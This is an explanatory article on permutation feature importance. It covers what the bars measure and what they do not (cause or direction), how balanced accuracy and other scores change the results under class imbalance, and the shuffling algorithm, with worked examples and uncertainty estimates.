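# Permutation feature importance and the direction of a feature's effect

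## The question a permutation importance chart answers

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained prediction model relies on each of its inputs. An analyst shuffles the values of one input across the cases and then scores the model again. The further the score falls, the more the model was relying on that input.

Researchers usually publish the results as a bar chart with one bar for each input. The chart does not show which inputs cause the outcome or which ones make it more likely.

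### Cases, features and labels

The data behind the chart form a table. Each row is a case, such as a flight or a patient. Most of the columns are features, which are properties recorded for every case, and one column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict. A two-class label takes one of two values, which analysts call positive and negative regardless of which is more desirable.

Many two-class labels begin as numbers. Lemay and Bastin (2026), in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*, worked with 652,781 flights at a major international airport. They measured each delay in minutes and labeled a flight as delayed if it was more than 15 minutes late. Just under 30 percent of the flights were. Their features included the weather, the time of day, whether the previous flight at the same gate had been late, and the walking time from the security checkpoint to the gate. The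 15-minute cutoff discards information, since flights 16 minutes late and four hours late get the same label.

A classifier is a model that predicts such a label. It usually turns the features of a case into a number between 0 and 1, then compares that number with a threshold to choose a class. The four flights below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Flight | Previous flight at gate late? | Walk from security (minutes) | Wind (km/h) | Label | Model's probability of delay | Predicted class |
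|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 12 | 20 | delayed | 0.71 | delayed |
| B | no | 4 | 15 | on time | 0.18 | on time |
| C | no | 11 | 45 | delayed | 0.42 | on time |
| D | yes | 6 | 10 | on time | 0.55 | delayed |

The model gets A and B right and C and D wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct C without changing the model's probabilities. This threshold is separate from the 15 minutes, which determine the true label.

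Different kinds of models produce probabilities in different ways. One model Lemay and Bastin tried was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each of which classifies a case through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about its features. The share of trees that assign the case to a class serves as the probability of that class. However, not every score between 0 and 1 is a probability. Astronomers who look for gamma rays from the ground use classifiers to separate them from the far more common cosmic-ray particles, and they call the resulting score "gammaness". Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, warn that gammaness is generally not a calibrated probability, because its value depends on the algorithm and on the mix of cases in the training data.

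Training, or fitting, is the step in which an algorithm uses cases with known labels, called the training data, to find a rule for making predictions from features. The resulting rule is the fitted model. A model can do very well on its training data by fitting patterns that occur there only by chance, which is called overfitting, so analysts hold some cases back and score the model on those. Lemay and Bastin randomly split their flights into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing, and computed permutation importance on the test flights.

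They then discarded the features with zero or negative importance, retrained the model, and scored it on the same test flights. Because they had already used those flights to choose the features, the final score may slightly overstate the model's performance.

They used the Python library scikit-learn, which can compute the measure on training or held-out data. Its documentation page, *Permutation feature importance*, explains that using held-out data highlights the features that help the model with new cases. A feature that matters on the training data but not on held-out data may cause overfitting.

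### Explaining a model after training

A person can understand a short decision tree by reading it from top to bottom, or a small regression by looking at its coefficients. A forest of a thousand trees is too large to read this way, so analysts use post-hoc explanation, which describes a model's behaviour after training without changing the model. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* divides post-hoc methods into those that use the internals of a particular type of model and those that only change the inputs and measure the output. Permutation importance is of the second kind, so it works equally well on a forest, a neural network or a regression.

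Molnar also separates local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which describe average behaviour over a data set. Permutation importance is global, so it cannot explain why the model gave flight C a probability of 0.42. Averaging can also hide a feature's importance in rare conditions. If freezing rain falls on three days a year, a model may depend on it heavily on those days, but the bar for freezing rain will still be short because almost all the flights in the data left in other weather.

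*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) distinguishes feature effects from feature importance. An effect method shows how the prediction changes as a feature's value changes, so its natural output is a curve. An importance method gives each feature a single number for its influence on how well the model predicts.

The usual chart shows those numbers as horizontal bars, sorted with the longest at the top. The length of a bar is the score on the intact data minus the score after shuffling. Some charts add whiskers or boxes to show how much this drop varied between shuffles. The drop is in the same units as the score. In scikit-learn's worked example, a regression on data from diabetes patients, body mass index has an importance of 0.176 under one score and about 873 under another, for the same model and patients. To interpret a bar, the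 reader needs to know which score the analyst used and its value before shuffling.

### From random forests to any model

Breiman introduced both random forests and permutation importance in the 2001 paper *Random Forests*. He thought a forest of trees could not be interpreted simply, but he wanted at least to know which variables its accuracy came from. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases, which leaves some cases the tree has never used. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among these unused cases, ran the cases down the tree, and repeated this for every tree and every variable. For each variable, he then charted the percentage by which shuffling raised the forest's error rate.

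Breiman called the approach "only a beginning". One of his examples used a table of 435 members of the United States Congress, with their yes-or-no votes on 16 issues as the features and their party, Republican or Democrat, as the label. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, so its bar stood far above the rest. Breiman checked the result by training a new forest on that vote alone, and its test error was 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16.

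Breiman's procedure shuffled the inputs of each tree separately, which tied it to models made of trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which appeared in its journal version in 2019, shuffled the inputs of the model as a whole, so that the measure applied to any prediction model. They named it model reliance and defined it as a ratio:

model reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled ÷ expected loss with the data intact

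Loss here is any measure of error for which lower is better. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The paper also allows importance to be defined as the loss with the feature scrambled minus the loss with the data intact. The calculation in scikit-learn is similar, but it uses a score, for which higher is better, so it subtracts the scrambled score from the intact one.

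Fisher and colleagues wanted a term that covered only the model, because other researchers had used "variable importance" both for facts about the world and for facts about a model. They chose "model reliance". Their paper begins with the observation that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on quite different features. A reliance value therefore describes only one fitted model, and scikit-learn's documentation includes the same warning about its own function.

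Permutation importance is now routine in many sciences. Besides the airport study, *Machine learning and Voronoi-based decision boundaries for Bacterial vaginosis* (Celeste, Sokolik and colleagues, 2026) used it on 616 vaginal swabs with 67 features, most of them the relative abundance of a group of bacteria. The label was bacterial vaginosis, a common disturbance of the vaginal bacteria, and the score was balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

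### Reliance, cause and direction

Readers look to permutation importance charts for information about reliance, cause and direction, but the bars measure only reliance. In Breiman's chart of the congressional votes, the long bar for the fourth vote means that the forest relied heavily on that vote to predict a member's party. It doesn't mean that the vote determined the member's party, since party is far more likely to shape the vote than the reverse. Readers also can't tell from the bar whether Republicans or Democrats voted yes.

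The word "importance" invites the confusion because it has several meanings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists five: that a feature is associated with the outcome, that it adds information to the other features, that it improves prediction, that it changes the output of a fitted model, or that it has a causal effect. These can coincide in simple settings, but in others a feature can be important in one sense and not in another.

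A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts a number by subtracting one feature from an exact copy of itself, where neither feature has any connection with the outcome. The two cancel, so the prediction is always zero. Shuffling one of them breaks the cancellation and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. Lemay and Bastin therefore slightly overstate what permutation importance shows when they describe it as the strength of a feature's association with the outcome.

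The drop in performance from permuting a feature also differs from the drop that would result from doing without it. Pagliaro and La Barbera describe permutation importance as one of several answers to the question "which features does this model rely on?" To measure the effect of doing without a feature, they recommend removing it and retraining the model, because a retrained model can make more use of the remaining features.

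In their airport study, Lemay and Bastin built one set of models for forecasting delays and another for finding their causes. The second set excluded what they call proxy features, such as a flight number's past record of delays, which help to predict a delay without causing it. Walking time from security was still one of the two most important features for departures. Lemay and Bastin doubt that it affects punctuality directly, and suggest that the airport may favour certain flights and give them the nearer gates. If so, moving a flight to a nearer gate would not by itself make it punctual. They chose the features using their judgement about how airports work, and the chart could not be used to check that judgement.

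*Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Predicting Reported Antibiotic Treatment*, an analysis of survey data on young children in 64 countries, reports permutation importance on 12,000 held-out observations and states that this measure does not establish a causal relationship.

The chart doesn't show direction because the drop in performance measures how much worse the predictions became, not whether they moved up or down. In the full data set of Celeste and colleagues, importance was positive both for *Gardnerella*, a group of bacteria associated with vaginosis (0.062), and for *Lactobacillus crispatus*, a species associated with health (0.008). To see which bacteria went with a positive diagnosis, the researchers had to draw separate plots of the model's predictions at different abundances.

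## What balanced accuracy counts and when to choose it

The choice of score can change which features appear important. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, three scores put the features in about the same order, but the patient's sex passed the example's cutoff for a clearly positive importance under only two of them. According to the documentation, the choice of score can matter much more for a classifier when one class is far more common than the other. Analysts often use balanced accuracy for such data.

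### The confusion matrix and the two rates

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's right and wrong predictions separately for each true class. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give this one for 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positive | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
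| Actual negative | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here (80 + 810) ÷ 1,000 = 0.89. A rule that called every case negative would score 0.90 without finding any positives. *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010) makes the general point that accuracy overstates performance when a classifier favors one class and that class is more common in the test data.

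The true positive rate, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of actual positives that the classifier gets right: 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80. The true negative rate, or specificity, is the same share for the actual negatives: 810 ÷ 900 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) ÷ 2 = (0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.85

The rule that labels everything negative has a rate of 0 for positives and 1 for negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy also averages the two rates, but it weights each by the size of its class. With rates of 0.80 for positives and 0.90 for negatives, accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89. The rate for negatives counts nine times as much as the rate for positives in this example.

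Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, interprets balanced accuracy as the probability that a classifier correctly labels a case picked at random from a randomly picked class. With two classes, a classifier that guesses without using the features has an expected score of 0.5, however often it guesses "positive".

Balanced accuracy also stays the same when the mix of classes changes, as long as the two rates stay fixed. Baygin and colleagues kept the rates at 0.80 and 0.90 and reduced the positives from half of the cases to one in a thousand. Balanced accuracy remained 0.85, while accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

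The scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* has an option that rescales the score so that random guessing gets 0. With two classes, where random guessing otherwise gets 0.5, this turns 0.85 into 0.70 and doubles the length of every bar in an importance chart.

### How far the score falls with a single feature

Suppose the classifier in the example uses only one feature. Shuffling randomly reassigns that feature's 1,000 values among the cases, and 170 of those values lead to a positive prediction. Each case therefore has a 17 percent chance of a positive prediction, whatever its label. On average, the classifier predicts positive for 17 of the 100 positive cases and 153 of the 900 negative cases.

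The expected true positive rate is now 0.17 and the expected true negative rate is 0.83. Balanced accuracy falls by 0.35, from 0.85 to 0.50, while accuracy falls by only 0.126, from 0.89 to (17 + 747) ÷ 1,000 = 0.764.

The result for balanced accuracy does not depend on the 17 percent. If the classifier calls a share *q* of the cases positive, the expected rates after shuffling are *q* and 1 − *q*, and their mean is always 0.5. For a classifier with one feature, therefore:

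expected drop in balanced accuracy = balanced accuracy − 0.5

Accuracy drops less than balanced accuracy because the two scores weight the same errors differently. Shuffling keeps the number of positive predictions at 170, but the classifier loses 63 true positives (from 80 to 17) and gains 63 false positives (from 90 to 153). Accuracy divides all 126 new errors by the 1,000 cases. Balanced accuracy divides the 63 lost true positives by the 100 actual positives and the 63 added false positives by the 900 actual negatives, then averages the results, 0.63 and 0.07.

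If π is the share of positives in the data, the same reasoning gives:

expected drop in accuracy = 4π(1 − π) × expected drop in balanced accuracy

The factor is 1 when the classes are equal in size, 0.36 when 10 percent of the cases are positive, and about 0.04 when 1 percent are. With 1 percent positives and the same rates of 0.80 and 0.90, shuffling would lower accuracy by 0.014, even though the classifier would have lost its only source of information.

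When a model has several features, shuffling one usually lowers balanced accuracy by less than the original score minus 0.5, because the other features keep the score above 0.5. The drop can be larger than that if the remaining features then lead the model to the wrong class. Balanced accuracy minus 0.5 is still useful for judging the length of a bar. In a model that scores 0.85, a bar of 0.30 is most of the model's 0.35 advantage over guessing. In a model that scores 0.55, even the most important feature will usually have a bar no longer than 0.05.

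### The two drops behind each bar

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so any drop in it is the mean of the drops in those two rates. This holds for any model, for a single repetition and for an average over many. In the example, the true positive rate falls by 0.63 and the true negative rate by 0.07, so balanced accuracy falls by 0.35.

The first drop is nine times the second only because there are nine times as many negatives as positives, so 63 cases are a larger share of the positives than of the negatives. The difference is not evidence that the feature matters only for recognizing positives, and it does not show whether high values of the feature raise or lower the prediction.

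With more than one feature, the two drops can have opposite signs. Suppose the classifier calls a case positive only if two features are both high, and the same 170 cases are high on both. The confusion matrix is the same as before. Shuffling one feature leaves each of those 170 cases with a 17 percent chance of a high value, and all other cases remain negative because the unshuffled feature is low. On average, 13.6 of the 80 true positives and 15.3 of the 90 false positives remain.

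The true positive rate falls by 0.664, but the true negative rate rises by 0.083 because most of the false alarms have disappeared. Balanced accuracy drops by 0.29, while accuracy rises from 0.890 to 0.898. The feature would therefore have negative importance on a chart that used accuracy, even though the classifier misses most of the positives without it.

Analysts should report the drop in recall for each class next to the drop in balanced accuracy, because drops of 0.35 and 0.35 would produce the same bar as drops of 0.63 and 0.07. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026) gives a similar reason for reporting accuracy, both rates and balanced accuracy together, which is that any one of them can stay the same while the confusion matrix changes. This takes little extra work because scikit-learn can compute several scores from the same shuffled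 predictions.

Class-wise importance is also useful when there are more than two classes. *Scalable Data Classification for Security and Privacy* (2020) describes a model that sorts data into types, such as addresses. The model's developers computed each feature's importance separately for each type, so they could check that the number of address lines ranked high for addresses, which an overall importance figure would not have shown.

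When positives are rare, the drop in the true positive rate is estimated from few cases. One changed prediction for a positive case moves that rate by 0.01 if there are 100 positives, but by 0.2 if there are five, which moves balanced accuracy by 0.1. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* argues that, on imbalanced data, permutation importance mostly reflects the larger class and varies more, and that adding permutations does not solve the problem. The dominance of the larger class affects accuracy much more than balanced accuracy, which gives the classes equal weight. The extra variability affects both metrics, and more permutations don't remove it because they reuse the same few positives.

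### What the threshold hides

Balanced accuracy uses only the predicted classes, so a change in predicted probability affects it only if the probability crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, if shuffling a feature lowers a positive case's probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the prediction is still positive and the case adds nothing to the drop in balanced accuracy. If shuffling lowers another positive case from 0.52 to 0.48, the prediction becomes wrong, which lowers balanced accuracy by 0.005 if there are 100 positive cases.

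Both changes affect log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, averaged over all cases. Importance is then the rise in log loss after shuffling. The move from 0.9 to 0.7, which balanced accuracy misses, raises the loss for that case by 0.25. This is about three times the rise of 0.08 from the move from 0.52 to 0.48, which balanced accuracy counts.

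Baygin and colleagues show that predicted classes at a fixed threshold can hide differences in the quality of a model's probabilities. They took 5,000 cases and made three versions of the predicted probabilities, one accurate, one too cautious and one too extreme. All three versions put the cases in the same order and gave the same predicted classes at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy was therefore 0.769 for each, but log loss was 0.477 for the accurate version, 0.519 for the cautious one and 0.547 for the extreme one.

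For this reason, a bar does not measure the size of a feature's effect on the probability. For a model that predicts a number by adding up separate contributions from the features, *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) mathematically relates a feature's permutation importance to the variance of its contribution. It finds no such simple relation for a classifier that applies a threshold of 0.5.

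The problem is worst for a model trained on very few positives, which may never predict a probability above 0.5. Such a model classifies every case as negative before and after any shuffle, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5 and every bar has zero length, even if it gives most positives higher probabilities than most negatives. When a chart shows only tiny bars, it helps to first check the score on the intact data.

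Moving the threshold can also greatly change the true positive and true negative rates without changing balanced accuracy. In another example by Baygin and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 gave a true positive rate of 0.820 and a true negative rate of 0.940, while a threshold of 0.28 gave rates of 0.950 and 0.807. Balanced accuracy was about 0.88 at both thresholds. A feature's importance may still differ between them, because different cases lie close to each threshold. A published chart should therefore state the threshold and how the analysts chose it.

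### Accuracy, AUC, F1 and log loss compared

The following table gives the expected drops for the classifier with one feature under several scores.

| Score | Before shuffling | After shuffling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.890 | 0.764 | 0.126 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| F1, rare class as positive | 0.593 | 0.126 | 0.467 |
| F1, common class as positive | 0.936 | 0.864 | 0.073 |

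F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. In terms of the four counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000 and kept the other three counts fixed, F1 stayed at 0.900. F1 also depends on which class analysts call positive. In the table, this choice alone changes the drop in F1 from 0.467 to 0.073, whereas balanced accuracy stays the same.

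F1 makes sense when the aim is to find members of one class and the rest are of little interest, as when astronomers search for quasars, the very bright centers of some distant galaxies. *The miniJPAS survey quasar selection V* (2025) uses F1 as its main score for permutation importance. It also reports importance for purity and completeness, the astronomers' names for precision and recall, so readers can see which of the two falls when a feature is shuffled.

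AUC (ROC-AUC) is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. Among the four flights in the earlier table, the delayed ones had probabilities of 0.71 and 0.42 and the punctual ones 0.18 and 0.55. The delayed flight has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Balanced accuracy for the same flights is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5.

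Like balanced accuracy, AUC does not depend on the mix of classes, and random scores give 0.5 on average. If a case's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, AUC changes only if the case drops below or level with some case of the other class. AUC is therefore a natural choice when people use a model to rank cases. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that looks for features to remove from models that rank content. The system measures importance with ROC-AUC and with the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the class mix.

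The system reports importance as a percentage change in the score, so a feature the model relies on gets a negative number. The drop from 0.85 to 0.50 would appear as −41 percent.

Balanced accuracy can be a better choice than AUC when classes are unequal in size. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) compared several methods for data in which one class is rare. One method did best on balanced accuracy, but all of them had similar AUCs. This can happen when models rank cases about equally well but differ in which cases end up above the threshold, a difference that matters if people will act on the predicted classes.

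Log loss suits models whose probabilities people use directly, for example to estimate a patient's risk. But a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A positive case with a predicted probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, about as much as 44 positives with a probability of 0.9. Log loss also depends on the mix of classes.

Accuracy measures only how many more errors the model would make when a feature is permuted, in a population with the same class mix as the test data. Balanced accuracy is the better choice when people act on predictions at a fixed threshold and performance on each class matters equally. However, weighting the classes equally gives each case in the smaller class more weight. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, one missed positive lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. With 1 percent positives, it lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. Analysts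 who know how harmful each type of error is may prefer a score that weights the errors accordingly.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing scores for medical image analysis by starting from the practical purpose and the properties of the data, including class imbalance. Studies that use balanced accuracy for permutation importance often justify it only by the properties of the data. For example, *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025), which predicts which children need help with language, explains that balanced accuracy accounts for class imbalance.

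### Simulations with unequal classes

Much has been written about how class imbalance affects predictions, but *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) notes that few studies have examined its effect on feature importance. An early one, *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013), compared Breiman's measure, which uses the error rate (equivalent to using accuracy), with a version that uses AUC.

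Janitza and colleagues generated data with 65 features. Fifteen had different means in the two classes: five differed strongly (by 1 standard deviation), five moderately (0.75) and five weakly (0.5). The other 50 were noise. The smaller class made up 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 5 or 1 percent of the cases, and the data sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. For each workable combination, they generated 100 data sets and trained forests of 1,000 trees. They recorded how often a feature with a real effect had a higher importance than a noise feature.

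The error-rate and AUC measures did equally well when the classes were equal in size. Both got worse as the smaller class shrank, but the error-rate measure did so faster. With 500 cases and a 1 percent minority, it ranked real features above noise only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The AUC measure could still tell them apart, even with only five cases in the minority class. With 1,000 cases, neither measure got much worse until the minority fell below 10 percent. Strong effects were easier to detect. Even with 100 cases, both measures found nearly all of them when the minority was at least 20 percent.

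To explain the failure, Janitza and colleagues calculated importance separately for each class, using data sets with 500 cases and a 5 percent minority. Shuffling a real feature raised the error rate much more in the minority class than in the majority class. Trees trained on such data predict the minority class only when a case has a particular combination of feature values. Shuffling easily destroys this combination in a minority case but seldom creates it in a majority case. The overall importance is roughly an average of the changes in the two classes' error rates, weighted 0.05 for the minority and 0.95 for the majority, so it was almost the same as the small change in the majority class.

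These class-wise results support giving the two classes equal weight, as balanced accuracy does. But the study did not test balanced accuracy, so the results don't show that it would have performed as well as AUC. Janitza and colleagues also tried the error rate in the minority class alone, and AUC did better than that too, so its advantage cannot come only from giving the minority class more weight. AUC probably also benefits from using the predicted probabilities, whereas the error rate and balanced accuracy use only the predicted classes.

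They got similar results with real data on RNA editing in plants. The data had 43 features. They added a shuffled copy of each feature as noise and removed cases from one class to create the imbalance. The AUC version was clearly better once the minority class was down to 30 percent, and its lead was greatest between 15 and 5 percent.

In both parts of the study, a smaller minority share also meant fewer minority cases, so the share alone may not be responsible for the decline. Nam and Han (2023), in *Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem*, repeated the simulation with 30 features, 15 of them noise, and varied the size of the data set and the class ratio. With 250 or 500 cases, every measure put all the features in the correct group (strong, moderate, weak or noise), even when the majority was 20 times as large as the minority. With 50 cases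 and the same 20-to-1 ratio, which leaves two or three minority cases, the accuracy-based measure misplaced 8 of the 15 real features and the AUC version misplaced 6. The number of minority cases seems to matter a great deal. However, Nam and Han ranked the features on their results over 100 simulated data sets, which makes the task easier than it is for an analyst with only one.

They also duplicated minority cases at random until the classes were equal in size, then trained the forest and computed the AUC-based importance. This put all 15 real features in the correct group, even with 50 cases. But copies of a case used to train a tree can also be among the cases used to score it, so the AUC no longer measures performance on new data.

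## Shuffling a feature and averaging the drop

The expected drops for the classifier with one feature are averages over every possible shuffle. In practice, analysts shuffle each feature a few times and average the results, so every published importance score includes some chance variation. The amount depends on the number of shuffles, the cases in the data and how the model was trained.

### The algorithm

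The calculation needs a fitted model, a table of cases with known labels, and a score.

1. Score the model on the intact table.
2. Copy the table and randomly reorder the values of one feature in the copy, leaving the labels and all other features in place.
3. Score the same model on the altered copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *K* scores for this feature.
5. Subtract the mean of those scores from the intact score.
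6. Put the feature back in its original order and go on to the next one.

If *s* is the intact score and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores after the *K* shuffles, then:

importance = *s* − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) ÷ *K*

This equals the average of the *K* separate drops, because the intact score is the same in every repetition.

The analyst never refits the model, since a retrained model could make up for the shuffled feature by using the others more. Keeping the model fixed also reduces computation. With 20 features and 10 repetitions, the method requires 200 extra rounds of predictions and no training.

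The function in scikit-learn's *_permutation_importance.py* follows these steps, with five repetitions by default. Users with a large table can set it to shuffle and score only a random subset of the cases, but version 1.7.2 still computes the intact score on all of them. Every drop then includes the difference between the model's intact scores on the full table and on the subset, which lengthens or shortens all the bars by the same amount. Analysts can avoid this by drawing the subset themselves and passing only those cases to the function.

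### Six cases worked by hand

Suppose a model has one feature and classifies a case as positive if the feature's value is above 5. The table shows six cases and two of the possible shuffles.

| Case | Label | Own value | Shuffle A | Shuffle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | positive | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | positive | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | negative | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | negative | 2 | 6 | 1 |
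| 6 | negative | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| **Drop** | | | 0.333 | −0.333 |

On the intact data, the model correctly classifies two of the three positives and two of the three negatives. After shuffle A, it correctly classifies only one of each. Shuffle B happens to give all three high values to the positives, so every prediction is correct and the drop is negative. The two drops cancel, so an analyst who ran only these two repetitions would report an importance of zero.

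There are 720 ways to arrange six values. The score depends only on how many of the three high values (9, 7 and 6) go to positive cases:

| High values given to positives | Shuffles | Balanced accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 324 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 324 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | −0.333 |

The mean drop is 0.167, which matches the formula for a classifier with one feature (0.667 − 0.5). The standard deviation, 0.224, is larger than the mean, and half the shuffles leave the score unchanged or raise it.

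Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces this variation. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, and it measures how far the mean typically falls from the average over all possible shuffles. It is 0.100 for 5 repetitions, 0.041 for 30 and 0.022 for 100. Reaching 0.01 would take about 500 repetitions.

The scikit-learn code includes a similar example. In the first column, three positive cases have the value 1 and three negative cases have the value 0. The other two columns contain only 9s. The model classifies all six cases correctly, so the expected drop for the first column is 0.5, and the standard deviation is again 0.224. Ten repetitions gave a standard deviation of 0.221 and a mean of 0.467, which is about half a standard error from 0.5. The constant columns have an importance of exactly zero because reordering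 identical values changes nothing.

### What the average approaches

With more repetitions, the mean drop approaches the average over all possible shuffles. Most tables have far too many shuffles to list, but across all of them each case receives each value equally often. An analyst can therefore get the same average by pairing each case with each value once.

Fisher and colleagues estimate the loss with the feature scrambled in nearly this way. They give each case the feature value of every other case in turn, keep its label and other features, and average the loss over all *n*(*n* − 1) pairings, where *n* is the number of cases. With six cases there are 30 pairings. Case 1, for example, receives the values 7, 3, 6, 2 and 1, and the model is right about it for two of them. The model is right in 7 of the 15 pairings for positives and 7 of the 15 for negatives, so balanced accuracy is 0.467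 and the drop is 0.200.

This is more than 0.167 because an ordinary shuffle sometimes gives a case its own value back, which changes nothing. That happens to each case in one shuffle out of *n*, so:

mean drop over all shuffles = (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × all-pairs drop

For the six cases, 5/6 × 0.200 = 0.167. With 1,000 cases, the two figures differ by 0.1 percent. Fisher and colleagues leave out the own-value pairings to make the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true population value.

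The all-pairs estimate has no shuffling noise, but with 1,000 cases it takes 999,000 predictions per feature, about ten times as many as 100 shuffles. For large tables, Fisher and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into two halves and exchanging the feature's values between them. This takes only one new prediction per case, but the result depends on how the cases are paired. If a feature has few distinct values and the score is an average over cases, the analyst can get an exact result with fewer predictions. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst can predict each case once with "yes" and once with "no", then weight the results by how common each answer is.

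### Reading the plus-or-minus figure

scikit-learn's diabetes example fits a linear regression that predicts how far the disease will progress, then computes importance on held-out patients with 30 repetitions. The score is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for, and its intact value is 0.356. The example lists four features. The last column below divides the plus-or-minus figure by the square root of 30.

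| Feature | Mean drop in R² | Plus or minus | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Body mass index | 0.176 | 0.048 | 0.009 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

The plus-or-minus figure is the standard deviation of the 30 drops. It measures how much the drop varies between shuffles, so it does not shrink with more repetitions. Readers who take it for the bar's margin of error will think the average is much more sensitive to shuffling than it is.

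The example lists only features whose mean drop is more than twice this standard deviation. That rule is a rough permutation test. If a feature had no connection with the label or with the other features, its original order would be just one more random order, and the intact score would look like a typical shuffled score. An intact score two standard deviations above the shuffled average would then be unusual. An analyst can also calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the feature had no such connections:

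p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the intact score) ÷ (*K* + 1)

The lowest possible p is 1/6 with 5 repetitions and 0.01 with 99. In the six-case example, half of all shuffles score at least as high as the intact data, so p stays near 0.5 however many repetitions the analyst does. The test requires held-out data, because a model fits the original order of its training data. A small p-value does not prove that the feature is connected with the label, since a connection with the other features alone can make p small.

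The four drops in the diabetes example add up to 0.524, more than the model's score of 0.356 before shuffling, so they are not shares of the model's performance. After a shuffle, the regression multiplies values from the wrong patients by its original coefficients, which can make its predictions worse than if it had no information about that feature.

The whiskers on importance charts have no standard meaning. In the lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they run from the 5 percent to the 95 percent quantile of the importance values across repetitions. Other charts use one standard deviation or a confidence interval, so the caption needs to define the whiskers.

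### Three sources of uncertainty

A feature's importance score can change if the analyst shuffles differently, uses different cases, or retrains the model. Repeating the shuffle more times reduces only the variation from shuffling.

The classifier with 100 positive and 900 negative cases and rates of 0.80 and 0.90 illustrates the first two. Its expected drop is 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.020 between shuffles. The sample of cases adds further error. The true positive rate has a standard error of 0.040, because it comes from only 100 cases, and the true negative rate has a standard error of 0.010. The standard error of their mean is ½ × √(0.040² + 0.010²), or about 0.021. The expected drop has the same standard error, since for this classifier it is balanced accuracy minus 0.5.

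| Repetitions | Standard error from shuffling | Standard error from the sample of cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Going from 10 repetitions to 100 takes ten times as much computing time and barely reduces the combined error. To reduce it further, the analyst needs more cases, especially positive ones.

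Arun and colleagues studied the same trade-off at Pinterest. They proved that, for AUC, the variance between shuffles shrinks at least in proportion to the number of cases if the model scores each case independently and neither class is very rare. They then shuffled each of 381 groups of features ten times, with 15,000 cases and with 150,000. The median standard deviation between shuffles was 2.6 to 3.2 times smaller with 150,000 cases. A tenfold increase in cases should reduce it by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

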